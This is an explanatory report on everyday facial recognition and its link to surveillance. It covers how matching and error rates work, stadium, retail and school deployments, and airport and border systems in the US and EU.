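# Everyday Facial Recognition and Its Bearing on AI Surveillance

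## What does face recognition do, and what does a system keep?

Face recognition is the automated comparison of face images to judge whether they show the same person. Police forces use it to look for suspects, but many people encounter it as face authentication, in which they show their face to confirm that they may enter a stadium, pay, board an aircraft or receive a service. Two arguments connect this everyday use with surveillance. The infrastructure argument is that everyday face recognition puts in place cameras, galleries (sets of stored faces that a search can run against) and links between them, all of which can later be used for surveillance. The acceptance argument is that everyday use makes people more willing to tolerate surveillance. Either argument could hold without the other, since a government might inherit the cameras but face a public that refuses to let it use them, or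 have a public that tolerates surveillance but no usable database.

The infrastructure argument relies on function creep, the use of a system or its data for purposes beyond the one its operator introduced it for. The acceptance argument relies on normalization, in which a practice that people once found strange or objectionable comes to seem ordinary. The outcome at issue in both is mass surveillance, the monitoring or searching of a whole population without individual suspicion. A search for a handful of people can still involve searching everybody. Fussey (2025) observes in *Facial recognition* that surveillance law normally requires some suspicion first, whereas cameras that scan a crowd check every face and rule out the innocent afterwards.

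### From camera to decision

At a stadium gate with face recognition, a camera photographs a season-ticket holder as she walks up. In the first step, called detection, software finds the face in the picture and brings it into a standard position. A neural network then turns the aligned face into a template, a list of numbers that the software can compare with others. Developers train the network to produce similar templates from two pictures of one person, even in bad light or with new glasses, and different templates from pictures of two people. The software compares the new template with a stored one and computes a similarity score. If the score reaches a set threshold, the system declares a match and the gate opens.

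*Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) describes this sequence and adds two components, one that rejects poor pictures and one that checks for attacks, such as a photograph held up to the camera. Patrick Grother works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the best-known public tests of these algorithms. He stresses that setting the threshold is a policy decision for the system's owner.

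Developers report the score on different scales, and it is not a probability that two pictures show the same person. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) gives examples of scales that run from 0 to 1, from 0 to 100 and from 300 to 10,000. A threshold that suits one product is therefore meaningless in another, and often in the next version of the same product.

### One face or many

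Verification, or one-to-one matching, checks whether a face matches one claimed identity. The season-ticket holder scans her card, the card points to her record, and the software compares her face with that record alone. It needs only one reference picture or template, which can be stored on a card, in a passport chip or on her phone. Fussey notes that such uses are less controversial because they need no large database and mostly involve consent.

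Identification, or one-to-many matching, searches a face against many stored faces to find out whose it is. Suppose the woman leaves her card at home. The gate must now compare her face with every ticket holder's, so someone must first assemble a gallery of those faces. Apart from the card, the two gates feel much the same to her, and they can use the same model of camera. American airports use one-to-many matching for departures. Grother describes different kinds of camera at the boarding gates, all served by one shared matching system.

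Live facial recognition is also a one-to-many search, but its gallery is a watchlist of people the operator wants to find or keep out. The software computes a template for every passer-by. The method doesn't require keeping templates that match nobody, so the operator decides whether to keep them. According to Fussey, London's Metropolitan Police scanned the crowd at the coronation of King Charles III in 2023 against a watchlist of around 9,000 people and made one arrest. Police also use retrospective facial recognition, searching a gallery with a recorded image after an event. These searches usually cover stored pictures of far more people than a live watchlist does.

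NIST points out that nearly everyone who passes the camera at a boarding gate is in the gallery, and that a false match might let a stowaway on board. Almost no one entering a stadium is on its watchlist, so a false match there flags a bystander.

Software that verifies faces needs little change to identify them. Many search algorithms run the one-to-one comparison against every entry in the gallery and sort the scores. An operator that keeps everyone's reference picture in one place for verification already has most of what a search requires. Where the operator keeps the templates is therefore a better guide to later uses than how it matches faces at the gate.

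### Where the templates sit

| Place | What it holds | Who can search it later |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own device | One person's template | Ordinarily nobody but the device itself; the venue receives only a result |
| A short-lived gallery | Everyone expected on one flight or at one match | The operator and anyone it admits, until deletion |
| A permanent central gallery | Everyone who has ever enrolled | The operator, and any later owner, agency or intruder with access, for as long as the gallery exists |

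Storage on the device gives the strongest protection, because a search of a million people would have to reach a million phones. The protection still depends on the manufacturer, which writes the software. A short-lived gallery protects people only if their templates are deleted, and deletion can be difficult. Some developers speed up searches by linking all the templates in a graph or index, and NIST lists the work of removing a person among the drawbacks of that design. A permanent gallery can later be used for purposes that nobody had in mind at enrolment. The law can limit who may search it, but the technical capacity to search it remains.

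Deleting templates also achieves little if the operator keeps the photographs, since software can compute new templates from them at any time. Many galleries do hold photographs. Operators need them when a human reviewer has to check the computer's suggestions, and photographs are also easier to reuse, because they work with any developer's algorithm, whereas templates from one developer's algorithm are generally useless to another's. In a 2026 article republished by the University of Reading, Kay Ritchie and Katie Gray, psychologists who study public attitudes to the technology, call it a misconception that face recognition captures and stores an image of a person's face, and explain that it creates a representation in numbers. The software does compare faces using those numbers, but many operators store the photographs as well.

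NIST's definition of a gallery includes the information attached to each picture, which can be loose. Its illustration includes a portrait from LinkedIn, a traveller on a particular flight and date, and an unknown person seen in London on 7 July 2005. An entry can be useful without a name. If a stadium keeps its gate pictures with the time and entrance, it has the same kind of record, and a later search can identify the person.

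### Two kinds of error

A system can wrongly accept two different people as the same, which is a false match, or fail to recognise the same person, which is a false non-match. If the operator raises the threshold, fewer strangers get through, but more genuine ticket-holders have to try again or find a steward. A phone maker and a night-club owner may reasonably choose different thresholds. Apple, for instance, puts the false match rate of Face ID, its phone-unlocking system, at about one in a million, and warns that a false match is more likely for twins, similar-looking siblings and children under 13.

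Some investigators use no threshold. Their software returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, perhaps eight, whatever their scores. If the person in the picture is not in the gallery, all eight are wrong, and only a human check can rule them out.

Accuracy has improved a great deal. Grother compares two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them, while one from 2024 and one from 2025 matched them strongly. NIST's one-to-one test had drawn more than 350 algorithms by March 2026, and even a product near the middle of the field does well. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that the algorithm in 112th place on border photographs had a false non-match rate of about 1.1% at a false match rate of one in a million.

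One-to-many search is the harder task, because the software has to reject every wrong entry in the gallery. Ritchie and Gray report that the 16 leading algorithms in NIST's test all miss fewer than 1% of the people they should find, at thresholds that limit false matches to 0.3% of searches. Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark* reports that the Japanese company NEC had the best result on a gallery of 12 million police mugshots, with an error rate of 0.07%.

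These results come from photographs that NIST already holds, many of them taken in fairly controlled settings, and a camera above a crowd takes worse ones. Grother shows that very small faces, of 32 by 24 pixels, can produce high similarity scores between strangers. The software can't tell identical twins apart, and long gaps between pictures still cause errors, especially for people who enrolled young. An algorithm that Clearview AI submitted in 2024 missed 15.5% of females and 22.3% of males ten years after they enrolled in their early teens.

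### Why the size of the gallery matters

Each extra face in a gallery is another chance of a false match. Call the false match rate of a single comparison *f*, and suppose that comparisons are independent. The chance that a search of *N* faces avoids every false match is (1 − *f*)^*N*, so the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

If *f*, the chance of a false match in a single comparison, is one in a million, then a search for somebody who is not in the gallery has about a 0.03% chance of a false match on a flight of 300 people and a 5.8% chance in a stadium gallery of 60,000. In a gallery of a billion, a false match is a near certainty, and a single search would return about a thousand of them on average. To reduce the chance to 5.8% for the billion-face gallery, the operator would need a threshold at which *f* is about one in 17 billion.

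Some algorithms can now be this strict. By the same formula, holding false matches to 0.3% of searches in a gallery of 12 million implies an *f* of about one in four billion, and the leading algorithms achieve that on good photographs while missing very few people. But the formula is only a model, and NIST cautions that some algorithms adjust scores to the gallery or search it in other ways. For some of these, the rate of false matches stays roughly flat as the gallery grows.

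The number of false alerts also depends on how many people walk past. NIST gives the example of a casino with a watchlist of 500 known cheats and the same *f* of one in a million. Each innocent visitor has a 1 in 2,000 chance of setting off an alert, so 10,000 visitors a day produce about five false alerts. If one real cheat turns up each day, five alerts in six are wrong. At the entrance of a 60,000-seat stadium, the same watchlist would produce about 30 false alerts per match.

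Operators can make a face recognition system look more accurate by choosing what to divide its errors by. Fussey describes a system that wrongly flags 100 people out of 100,000 passers-by. Its operator can advertise an accuracy above 99% by counting everyone it didn't flag as a success. For a watchlist, the share of alerts that are correct is a less misleading figure, and it depends heavily on how many wanted people are in the crowd.

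### Who bears the errors

The rate *f* also varies between groups of people. In 2019 NIST tested algorithms on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people and found that most of the algorithms produced more false matches among women, people from East Asia and Africa, the old and the very young. Large gaps persist in later algorithms. One from 2023 was tested at a threshold meant to give 3 false matches in 100,000 comparisons. Its rate was about 1 in 16,000 between Polish men aged 20 to 35 and about 1 in 72 between Nigerian women over 65.

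In NIST's one-to-many test, one algorithm gave false matches about 200 times as often for East Asian women as for Eastern European women. The test's gallery held more than three times as many East Asian women, which created more chances for error, but this explains only about a factor of three. With another algorithm, no group had false matches more than three times as often as Eastern European women, so buyers can choose an algorithm with a much smaller disparity.

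The two kinds of error have different causes. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* traces false non-matches largely to photography, such as poorly lit dark skin or a camera at the wrong height for a very tall person. Better cameras can fix these problems. False matches occur even with excellent pictures and can arise when the training data contained too few faces from a group. Some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on Chinese faces, which fits that explanation.

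Ritchie and Gray write, more reassuringly, that the leading algorithms have only slightly higher false match rates for non-white faces, all below 0.5%. Much of the market could still do worse. And a rate of 0.5%, though small for one person at a passport gate, would produce 300 false alerts in a crowd of 60,000.

A toy example from NIST shows how group differences combine with gallery size. A gallery holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men, and the false match rate is one in 100,000 between women and one in 10 million between men. When the system searches for 1,000 women and 1,000 men who are not in the gallery, about 200 of the women and about 8 of the men get a false match, although women make up only a fifth of the gallery. NIST advises setting the threshold for whichever group has the most false matches. This produces more false non-matches for everybody, which causes queues at a busy gate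 and gives the operator a reason to lower the threshold again.

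## How have stadiums, shops and other venues taken it up?

The National Football League (NFL), the top competition in American football, limited its new facial authentication system to credential holders, such as team staff, vendors and journalists, according to PolitiFact's *NFL to use facial authentication technology*. An Instagram post in August 2024 wrongly warned that the league would check the identity of everyone at its games by face.

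Venues use similar cameras to admit ticket holders, check staff and search crowds for people on a watchlist, so these uses are easy to confuse. Ticket holders usually choose to enrol, while staff have to submit a photograph to get their pass. People in a searched crowd do nothing to take part, and may not know that a search is under way. Stanley (2024), a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, distinguishes face recognition that people use from face recognition used on them. He still advises fans not to enrol for face tickets, because he fears that people will have to show their faces as identification across society.

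### From selfie to seat

Major League Baseball (MLB) runs an admission system called Go-Ahead Entry. A fan with a ticket opens the league's app and takes a selfie. Software turns the picture into a template, which MLB calls a token, and links it to her account. MLB (2023) said at the launch that it then deletes the picture. At the ballpark, she walks through a marked lane without stopping while a camera scans her face and the software finds her token. Her name appears on a screen in front of the staff. A Philadelphia Phillies official praised this feature in INTIX's *MLB uses cutting edge tech to tell fans go ahead enter* because it lets staff greet her personally. MLB tells fans that it deletes the footage shortly afterwards, but it keeps the token.

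MLB calls its system "facial authentication", but because the fan shows no card, the system has to run a one-to-many search, comparing the fan's face with those in a central gallery. Keeping only the tokens, and not the selfies, does limit reuse by anyone with different software.

Sources disagree on whether a fan's companions must be scanned. MLB's terms require everyone in the party to consent and have their faces scanned. But Twin Cities Business' *Target Field Teases New Facial Recognition Entry Tech* reported that only the ticket buyer must scan in, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Phillies fans can enter Citizens Bank Park via facial recognition starting Monday* (2023) reported that one enrolled fan could bring a group, including children. Both accounts could be true if companions don't have to enrol but still pass in front of the camera. The Republic's *MLB testing hands-free entry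 for fans utilizing facial authentication, AI security* reported that the camera in Philadelphia at first captured too many faces in the background, and that staff solved the problem by spacing people out.

Some systems also require an identity document. Jadhav (2026), in *Veridas biometrics added to ticketing platform to address fraud, uncontrolled resale*, describes enrolment that begins with a one-time scan of a government document to establish the account holder's identity. Because this ties each face to a legal name, the resulting gallery is more useful to an outsider than one made of selfies. In Chile, Veridas's system also checks fans against a national registry kept by the football association. The company says more than 2,000 people entered a World Cup qualifier against Uruguay this way, at about one second each. The system used six mobile devices and no turnstiles, according to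 Biometric Update's *Veridas puts biometric ticketing on road to FIFA World Cup*, so a venue can adopt face entry without rebuilding its gates.

### Baseball and American football

Major League Baseball (MLB) opened its first facial recognition entry lanes in Philadelphia on 21 August 2023, and seven clubs used them in 2024. By the start of the 2025 season, at least ten of the 30 clubs had installed or announced them. Twin Cities Business listed nine of those ballparks, and Biometric Update's *MLB Go-Ahead Entry adds new parks to growing biometric roster* lists the tenth, Dodger Stadium in Los Angeles. NEC supplies the technology, and MLB wants it in every ballpark eventually.

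Each ballpark has used the system at only a few gates. At the start of the 2024 season, Houston had it at five gates, Washington and Philadelphia at three each and San Francisco at two, according to Stadium Tech Report. MLB also used it at All-Star events in Arlington, Texas, but the home club, the Texas Rangers, had not decided to adopt it for ordinary games. Fans who prefer a ticket can still use one. Minnesota kept ticket scanning at every entrance, and Milwaukee kept it at most entrances and said it might add face gates if the first two proved popular, according to Biometric Update's *American Family Field to get biometric gates with MLB Go-Ahead Entry*.

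Clubs have nevertheless offered fans incentives to use facial recognition entry. The Tampa Bay Rays gave two free tickets to fans who enrolled and reserved one gate for them, according to Biometric Update's *MLB pushes ahead with biometric entry as teams offer free tickets*. Fans can still refuse such offers, but the offers make enrolment numbers a poor guide to how many fans wanted the system itself.

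Among American football teams, the Cleveland Browns made the most use of facial recognition to admit ticket holders. They began a voluntary trial in 2020 and reported 35,000 enrolled fans. In 2023 more than 10,000 people a game, a little over a tenth of attendance, entered by face scan, according to ASIS International's *NFL Stadiums to Use Facial Recognition*. The club's principal owners have invested in Wicket, which supplies the NFL's credential system.

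Venues can start with facial recognition for staff and later extend it to customers. At Gillette Stadium near Boston, home of the New England Patriots, NWN already handled staff credentials by face when the stadium's owner signed a five-year agreement with the company in April 2025 (Biometric Update, *Gillette Stadium looks to facial recognition for ticketing, payments, more*). The stadium next planned to offer fans ticketless entry and payment by face at the food stands (Nawrocki, 2025, *Biometrics Could Change How Patriots Fans Pay at the Stadium*). This is a mild case of expansion, because the stadium announced the plans openly and fans can decline to take part. But it supports one part of the infrastructure argument, that a venue with a working system can add a use more easily than one starting from nothing.

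### The 2026 World Cup

Gillette was also one of the 16 stadiums that hosted the men's football World Cup in June and July 2026. Ranking Digital Rights' *No Fair Play* (2026), a study of the companies that supplied surveillance equipment around the tournament, asserts that fans could not attend without being filmed, biometrically identified and tracked.

The entry rules do not support this. FIFA, the sport's governing body, required a valid ticket in its mobile app, and its instructions do not mention a face scan. Despite its name, FIFA's "Fan ID" was a souvenir card that fans collected after they had entered. FIFA's *Unlock the experience of a lifetime* (2026) states that nobody needed it to get in.

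FIFA's American tournament company used face recognition only at "FIFA Clubs" for guests of its VIP hotels. FIFA's privacy notice, *Facial Recognition Technology*, took effect on 10 July, nine days before the final. Under the notice, the cameras could also scan companions and anyone else in view. FIFA promised to delete new images and templates after matching, within a day at most, and the guests' reference photographs after 31 July, with exceptions for investigations and legal claims. The notice does not cover the stadiums' own systems.

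Three World Cup host stadiums, in Boston, Miami and Atlanta, had facial recognition systems, according to WIRED's *Soccer Fans, You're Being Watched* (2026). After working on the Ranking Digital Rights study, dos Santos Dias and Ucciferri (2026) wrote in *The Silent World Cup Winners are the Companies Normalizing Surveillance* that at least two venues had used face recognition at the tournament. The Next Web's *Your face is the ticket* described the Boston system as optional.

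| Stadium | Reported system | Supplier | Evidence for the tournament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gillette, near Boston | Entry and payment for fans who register | NWN | WIRED reported the roll-out in June 2026, and The Next Web described it in World Cup coverage |
| Mercedes-Benz, Atlanta | Entry by face, from a 2022 pilot that the stadium expanded in 2024 | Wicket | WIRED named it, but Ranking Digital Rights relied on a news report from September 2024 |
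| Hard Rock, Miami | Technology similar to Boston's | Not named | A brief mention by WIRED |

The evidence is strongest for Gillette, but even there, none of these accounts describes a World Cup spectator entering by facial recognition. The tickets were in FIFA's app, so a stadium would have had to connect its own system to that app to admit anyone that way. Probably a few host stadiums had the equipment and most spectators entered with a phone.

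Cities also added cameras outside the stadiums. Ranking Digital Rights reports that the State of Mexico installed a network of 5,000 with biometric identification, which the authorities intend to keep. Vancouver promised to decommission its extra cameras after the tournament. Kansas City planned a two-year trial of face recognition on buses, but delays kept it from being ready for the tournament. The Mexican cameras were for public security from the start, so they are evidence that big events leave surveillance equipment behind, but not that ticketing systems become surveillance systems.

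### Brazil's requirement

American clubs offer face entry as an option, but Brazil's General Sports Law of June 2023 requires arenas that hold more than 20,000 people to identify spectators biometrically. It gave them two years to comply. The law doesn't specify facial recognition, but clubs have generally chosen it. The same law requires cameras at the turnstiles and a control room that can monitor the crowd and register spectators' biometrics. A fan who objects can't choose an ordinary ticket lane instead, as she could in Minnesota.

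Face ticketing has already helped police at one Brazilian stadium, where it led to the arrest of several wanted criminals, according to ASIS International. The requirement has also given Brazilian suppliers experience they can sell abroad. In September 2026, the Brazilian company Bepass and its partner Sports Crowd tried a system at the Atanasio Girardot stadium in Medellín, Colombia, according to *Son brasileros y colombianos quienes montaron la identificación facial que se estrenó* (García, 2026).

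### European football

In April 2026, *Moving Goalposts*, a report by the campaign group Privacy International, concluded that facial recognition was not yet widespread in the Premier League and urged clubs to consider the consequences before systems became entrenched. It found that British police had used the technology more at football than clubs had. South Wales Police scanned crowds at the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff and got more than 2,000 false matches. London's Metropolitan Police used live facial recognition around a match between Arsenal and Tottenham in 2023, including on nearby public transport. In both cases, police were searching for people on watchlists, not checking tickets.

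Elsewhere in Europe, data protection authorities intervened when Valencia and Osasuna in Spain and Metz in France tested biometric systems to control entry or find banned supporters. The Spanish regulator fined Osasuna. Privacy International reports that the regulators judged the systems unnecessary, because less intrusive methods such as digital tickets worked, and doubted that fans under pressure to take part had freely consented. Some clubs have challenged the decisions.

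### What venues gain

Venues' stated reasons for adopting face entry include shorter queues, less ticket fraud, control over resale and the exclusion of banned fans. Speed is the easiest of these to measure, but the figures come from the systems' sellers and operators. MLB claims that its lanes admit people about 2.5 times as fast as ordinary ones, but according to Stadium Tech Report, the league does not release performance figures for individual ballparks. A lane may also move quickly because only a small minority of fans use it, and could slow down if everybody did.

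Tying a ticket to its holder's face makes unauthorised resale harder, because the gate won't open for the new buyer's face. Phone tickets can also prevent resale to some extent. For all 104 World Cup matches, FIFA tied every ticket to its app and refused screenshots and photographs of tickets. The arrests in Brazil show that a facial recognition system can find wanted people, but not that it reduced crime at matches.

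Suppliers also cite enrolment numbers as evidence that the public likes the technology. In November 2026 Wicket announced that 82% of attendees had opted in. According to Pragnell (2026), in *Most conference attendees opt in for facial authentication, Wicket finds*, this is the average for registered attendees at the chipmaker NVIDIA's technology conference, GTC, in 2025 and 2026. The organisers offered enrolment as part of registration. The usual alternative to face check-in at such events is collecting a badge at a desk. Salesforce reported that face check-in was three times as fast as badge collection at its own conference, Dreamforce.

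The 82% is therefore the share of people at one technology company's event who accepted a convenient offer while already filling in a form. It shows that large majorities will enrol when the offer comes at the right moment and the alternative is a queue. It can't be applied to sports crowds, where the Browns' figures imply that most people still used an ordinary ticket, and it doesn't measure support for surveillance, since nobody asked the attendees about that.

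### Madison Square Garden's lawyers

Madison Square Garden, an arena in New York, began scanning attendees' faces in 2018. Stanley notes that its owner presented this as a security measure. The company later used face recognition to keep out lawyers whose firms represented people suing it. In November 2022, guards at Radio City Music Hall, which the same company runs, stopped Kelly Conlon, a lawyer who had come to the Christmas show with her daughter's Girl Scout troop. Her firm was involved in a lawsuit against a restaurant in the same corporate group, but she had not worked on the case.

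New York's attorney general wrote to the owner with concerns that the policy broke the state's civil rights law, according to Orrick's *Facial Recognition Technology Use in Stadiums* (2025). Privacy International objects that people had no prior notice and no clear way to challenge a refusal, although the company said it had written to the firms beforehand.

This is a clear case of function creep, in which a venue owner used a security system against its legal opponents. The company reused the cameras and matching software at the door, but it took the lawyers' photographs from their firms' websites, so it did not need a gallery of ticket holders. A person who had never enrolled in anything could still end up on the watchlist.

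MLB designed Go-Ahead Entry to be separate from any security or monitoring system, an official told The Republic. The Kansas City Royals likewise told Wilmore (2024), in *Royals give go-ahead to face-scan ballpark entry*, that they use the data only for entry. But this separation depends on the operator's decisions, because the entry cameras could check faces against a watchlist if the league or a club chose to load one. Disputes over such promises have already reached the courts. Orrick describes a 2024 class action alleging that a sports venue had scanned more than 100,000 visitors since 2021 and illegally shared and profited from the data.

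### Shops that look for thieves

Shops generally need to identify only the people whom staff suspect of theft or violence. They put these people on a watchlist, scan everyone who comes in and alert an employee to a match. Customers do not enrol, and the only way to avoid the scan is usually to shop elsewhere.

The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, alleged that the company filled its watchlist with poor pictures from security cameras and employees' phones, and that the system produced thousands of false matches. Staff followed customers, searched them or accused them in front of others. In one incident they stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. In December 2023 the company agreed to a settlement that barred it from using the technology for surveillance for five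 years.

A New Zealand trial had better safeguards. In 2024 Foodstuffs North Island, a supermarket company, tested live facial recognition in 25 shops for six months. The cameras scanned about 226 million faces, counting repeat visits, and the system deleted nearly all of them within a minute. Staff confirmed 1,208 of the system's 1,742 alerts, or about 69%, which works out to one confirmed match for roughly every 187,000 faces scanned. Serious harmful behaviour fell by an estimated 16%, according to an evaluation, and in 2025 the country's privacy commissioner found that the trial had complied with the law. The trial provides far better evidence of a benefit than any stadium has offered, though it covered only one company over a short period.

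Watchlists become more powerful when shops share them. In Britain, a company called Facewatch lets a shop submit a picture of a suspect and alerts other subscribers when the same person walks in. One employee's mistake can therefore exclude someone from several shops, and that person may never have seen the accusation. The purpose of a search also matters. In September 2025, Australia's privacy commissioner ruled that Kmart had broken the law by scanning everyone who entered 28 of its shops to detect refund fraud.

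### Paying by face, and schools

Payment by face works much like a face ticket, but the face is linked to a bank account or digital wallet instead of a seat. The Chinese payment service Alipay introduced it at a KFC restaurant in Hangzhou in 2017. Customers there also entered a phone number, which allowed a one-to-one check. Where customers pay with only their face, a false match charges the wrong person. Unlike a gate alone, a payment system also records where each customer was and what she bought.

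Schools have used the same method to speed up lunch queues. In October 2021 nine schools in North Ayrshire, Scotland, began taking canteen payments by face, and the council suspended the system after Britain's data protection regulator made enquiries. In 2024 the regulator reprimanded Chelmer Valley High School in Essex for introducing face payment without first assessing the risks. The school had assumed consent unless parents opted out.

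Other schools have used face recognition to watch over pupils. A school in Skellefteå, Sweden, used it to record the attendance of 22 pupils for three weeks, and in 2019 the Swedish regulator fined the municipality 200,000 kronor. The families had agreed, but the regulator held that pupils depend too much on their school for their consent to count as freely given. In 2020, the school district in Lockport, New York, switched on a system that searched for people on a watchlist, such as sex offenders and suspended staff. Parents and civil liberties groups fought it, and in September 2023 New York State banned face recognition in its schools.

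## How is face recognition used at borders and airports?

Border officers have always had to check that a traveler is the person in the passport, and a camera at passport control automates that check. Governments have automated it in two ways, which differ greatly in what data remains available for later searches.

### The passport chip and the prepared gallery

At many automated gates, the traveller places an electronic passport on a reader. The reader copies the photograph stored on the chip and checks a digital signature to confirm that nobody has altered the data. A camera takes a new picture, and the software compares the two. This is verification, so it needs no gallery. A government may choose to keep the new photograph and a record of the crossing, but the comparison works without them.

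US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) mostly searches a gallery instead. *Collection of Biometric Data From Aliens Upon Entry to and Departure* (2025), a rule from CBP's parent department, the Department of Homeland Security, describes how the agency's Traveler Verification Service works. Before a flight, the airline sends CBP its passenger list. CBP then gathers the photographs the government already holds of those passengers, from passport, visa and immigration applications and earlier border crossings. The service turns them into templates and stores them as a gallery for that flight. At the departure gate, a camera sends each passenger's picture to the service, which searches the gallery and reports whether it found a match.

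Some airlines accept a match in place of a boarding pass. If the search fails, a gate agent checks the passport by hand. CBP officers are not usually at the gate, so the system notifies them on a mobile device and they decide whether to investigate.

People who cross a land border on foot aren't on a passenger list, so CBP compares their faces with the photos on their passport chips where it can. The rule also describes local photo galleries of foreigners who often cross at a particular port, although another passage states that CBP creates no galleries for land crossings. FedScoop reports that CBP is also evaluating devices for travellers in vehicles.

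Some commenters on the draft rule argued that CBP should rely on one-to-one checks, which they considered safer for privacy. CBP replied that airlines would have to buy equipment to read the chips and that each check would take longer. CBP had another reason to prefer galleries, since the government already held photographs to compare faces with. In the Biometrics Institute's *20-year Anniversary Report*, CBP says this was partly why it chose faces. People had supplied many of those photographs to get a passport or visa, and CBP now uses them to identify those people among a flight's passengers. Congress ordered a biometric entry and exit system, so this is a lawful and fairly mild extension of the photographs' original use. It still fits the infrastructure argument, because the existing photographs made the new use easy to add.

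The gallery for one flight is small, which keeps false matches rare. CBP requires the system to match at least 97% of eligible travellers and falsely accept no more than 0.1%. On a flight with 300 such passengers, it could fail to recognise nine and still meet the standard. In CBP's own analysis, the match rate was above 98%.

CBP promoted its face recognition service to airlines at an industry conference in 2019. In *CBP facial recognition is a service for the airline industry* (2024), Papers, Please!, a campaign against identity checks on travellers, describes the presentation, which it obtained after a five-year wait. CBP's slides denied in capital letters that this was a surveillance programme. But according to the campaign, CBP wanted the service to identify passengers at every stage of their journey, so that airlines and airports would not need their own software or databases. This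 arrangement reduces the number of companies that hold face images, but it makes the whole airport depend on the government's collection.

### What the American rule requires

A rule that took effect on 26 December 2025 lets DHS photograph every foreigner who enters or leaves the United States. It covers permanent residents, as well as children under 14 and people over 79, whom earlier rules exempted. It also removed a cap that limited exit trials to 15 airports and seaports. A foreigner who refuses to be photographed may be denied entry or found to have broken the terms of their stay.

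American citizens may decline face recognition and ask for a manual check. Dual nationals who present themselves as foreigners lose that choice unless they can show evidence of their American citizenship.

CBP does not yet use the power everywhere. By the end of 2022 it was comparing faces at arrivals in every commercial airport, but covering departures has been harder because American airports were not built with exit controls. CBP expected to have 97% of the exit programme in place by 2024 and missed that target. It now expects to cover all commercial airports and seaports, for both arrivals and departures, within three to five years of the rule.

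How long a picture lasts depends mainly on the traveller's citizenship:

| Picture | Who keeps it | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| New photograph of a US citizen | CBP | Until it confirms citizenship, and at most 12 hours |
| New photograph of a foreigner | CBP, in its internal cloud | Up to 14 days |
| The same photograph, after transfer | DHS, in its central biometric database | Up to 75 years for some records |
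| Gallery for a flight or ship | CBP, in an external cloud | Up to 12 hours after arrival or departure |
| Copy on an airline's or airport's camera | Nobody, under CBP's terms | The company must delete it once CBP has received it |

The gallery for a flight is therefore short-lived, but CBP assembles it from permanent collections and adds foreigners' new photographs to one of them. So deleting the gallery does little to limit what the government can search later, though it does limit what a thief could take from the cloud service.

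During a trial in 2019, a CBP subcontractor copied about 184,000 images of travellers to its own network, where hackers stole them. CBP has since carried out 14 security and privacy assessments and found no partner keeping photographs in breach of the agency's terms.

DHS denies that the programme is surveillance. It says the cameras are in plain view, stand only where identity checks already took place and do not draw on security footage. This is a fair description of the cameras at the gate, but the regulation lets DHS photograph departing foreigners to establish identity "or for other lawful purposes", and other federal agencies and foreign partners can access the central database if DHS approves. Immigration officers have since used border photographs to identify people in the street.

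### How many people decline

CBP has published several estimates of how many people decline a face check. In 2019 it observed 13,000 travellers at one airport over two days and calculated that 0.18%, or about 23 people, had opted out. A larger study of departures in August 2021 found an opt-out rate of 0.28%. CBP's records show rates of 0.13% for citizens arriving by air and 0.21% for citizens crossing a land border on foot.

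The study of departures gives the refusal rate as a share of outbound travellers. If those travellers include foreigners who had no right to refuse, the rate among citizens was somewhat higher. Refusal is still rare in every setting that CBP has measured.

It is harder to say why so few travellers opt out. Most may not mind being scanned. Others may not know that they have a choice, since CBP acknowledges that some locations lacked adequate signs. Some citizens have complained that, after declining, they were sent for extra inspection or told they could not board. DHS says that CBP and the airlines make every effort to avoid this, but concedes that a manual check may be slower. To opt out, a passenger with a queue behind her has to find an agent and ask for different treatment, whereas one who does nothing gets scanned. The figures show that few people object strongly enough to do this, but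 they are weak evidence that the rest would have enrolled if somebody had asked them first.

The signs can also mislead by overstating who may opt out. CBP's *Privacy Information* (2026), a notice for departure gates, says that anyone who does not want to be photographed may request manual verification, but it does not mention that the rule gives only citizens this choice.

### Face checks at security lanes

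The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) uses face recognition at security checkpoints in the United States to confirm domestic passengers' identity before screening them. The TSA has tried both designs. In an early trial, it used CBP's gallery service at a security lane. ID Tech reported that the TSA's devices deleted travellers' data within two minutes and a failed match led to further scrutiny and an alert to a CBP officer.

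The TSA then chose one-to-one checks for ordinary lanes. The passenger hands over or inserts a driving licence or passport, and a camera compares their face with the photo on it. The agency counted 84 airports with these machines in 2024 and about 250 in 2025, and plans to equip more than 400. It says it deletes the pictures after the check, except during limited tests. Anyone, including foreigners, may decline and have an officer look at the document instead.

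A faster lane called Touchless ID also uses CBP's gallery service. Passengers can use it without showing a document if they belong to PreCheck, the TSA's trusted traveller scheme, have stored their passport details with the airline and have opted in. The TSA planned to offer it at 65 airports by the spring of 2026.

Touchless ID is more voluntary than the ordinary lane, because only passengers who sign up are added to its gallery, but it relies more on central storage. In the ordinary lane, passengers face a camera by default, and the system compares their face with the picture on the document they are carrying. A system with stronger consent therefore doesn't necessarily rely less on central storage.

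### The European Entry/Exit System

The European Union built a new collection of face images. Its Entry/Exit System (EES) replaces passport stamps for short-stay visitors. It covers non-EU citizens entering the Schengen area, 29 European countries that have abolished routine checks at their shared borders. Foreigners with residence permits are exempt.

On a first visit, the border authority records the traveller's passport details, a facial image and four fingerprints, as Parltrack summarises the law. Children under 12 give no fingerprints, and visitors with visas usually gave theirs when they applied. On later visits, the authority compares the traveller with the stored record. According to the European Commission's *Entry/Exit System (EES)*, the system also logs the date, time and place of each crossing, works out how long the person may stay and alerts governments when that time runs out.

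A visitor's record stays in the database for three years if they leave on time and five if they overstay, far less than the American maximum of 75 years. But a new trip can restart the three-year period, so a regular visitor's record may never expire.

Designated national law enforcement authorities and Europol, the EU's police agency, can also request a search of the data to prevent, detect or investigate terrorism or other serious crime, according to EUR-Lex's official summary, *The European Union's Entry/Exit System*. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/2226* (2017), which established the system, requires the search to be necessary and proportionate in a specific case, and the police must have reasonable grounds to think it will help. They send the request to a separate office, which checks that it meets these conditions before running the search. In an emergency,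 the office can run the search first and check afterwards.

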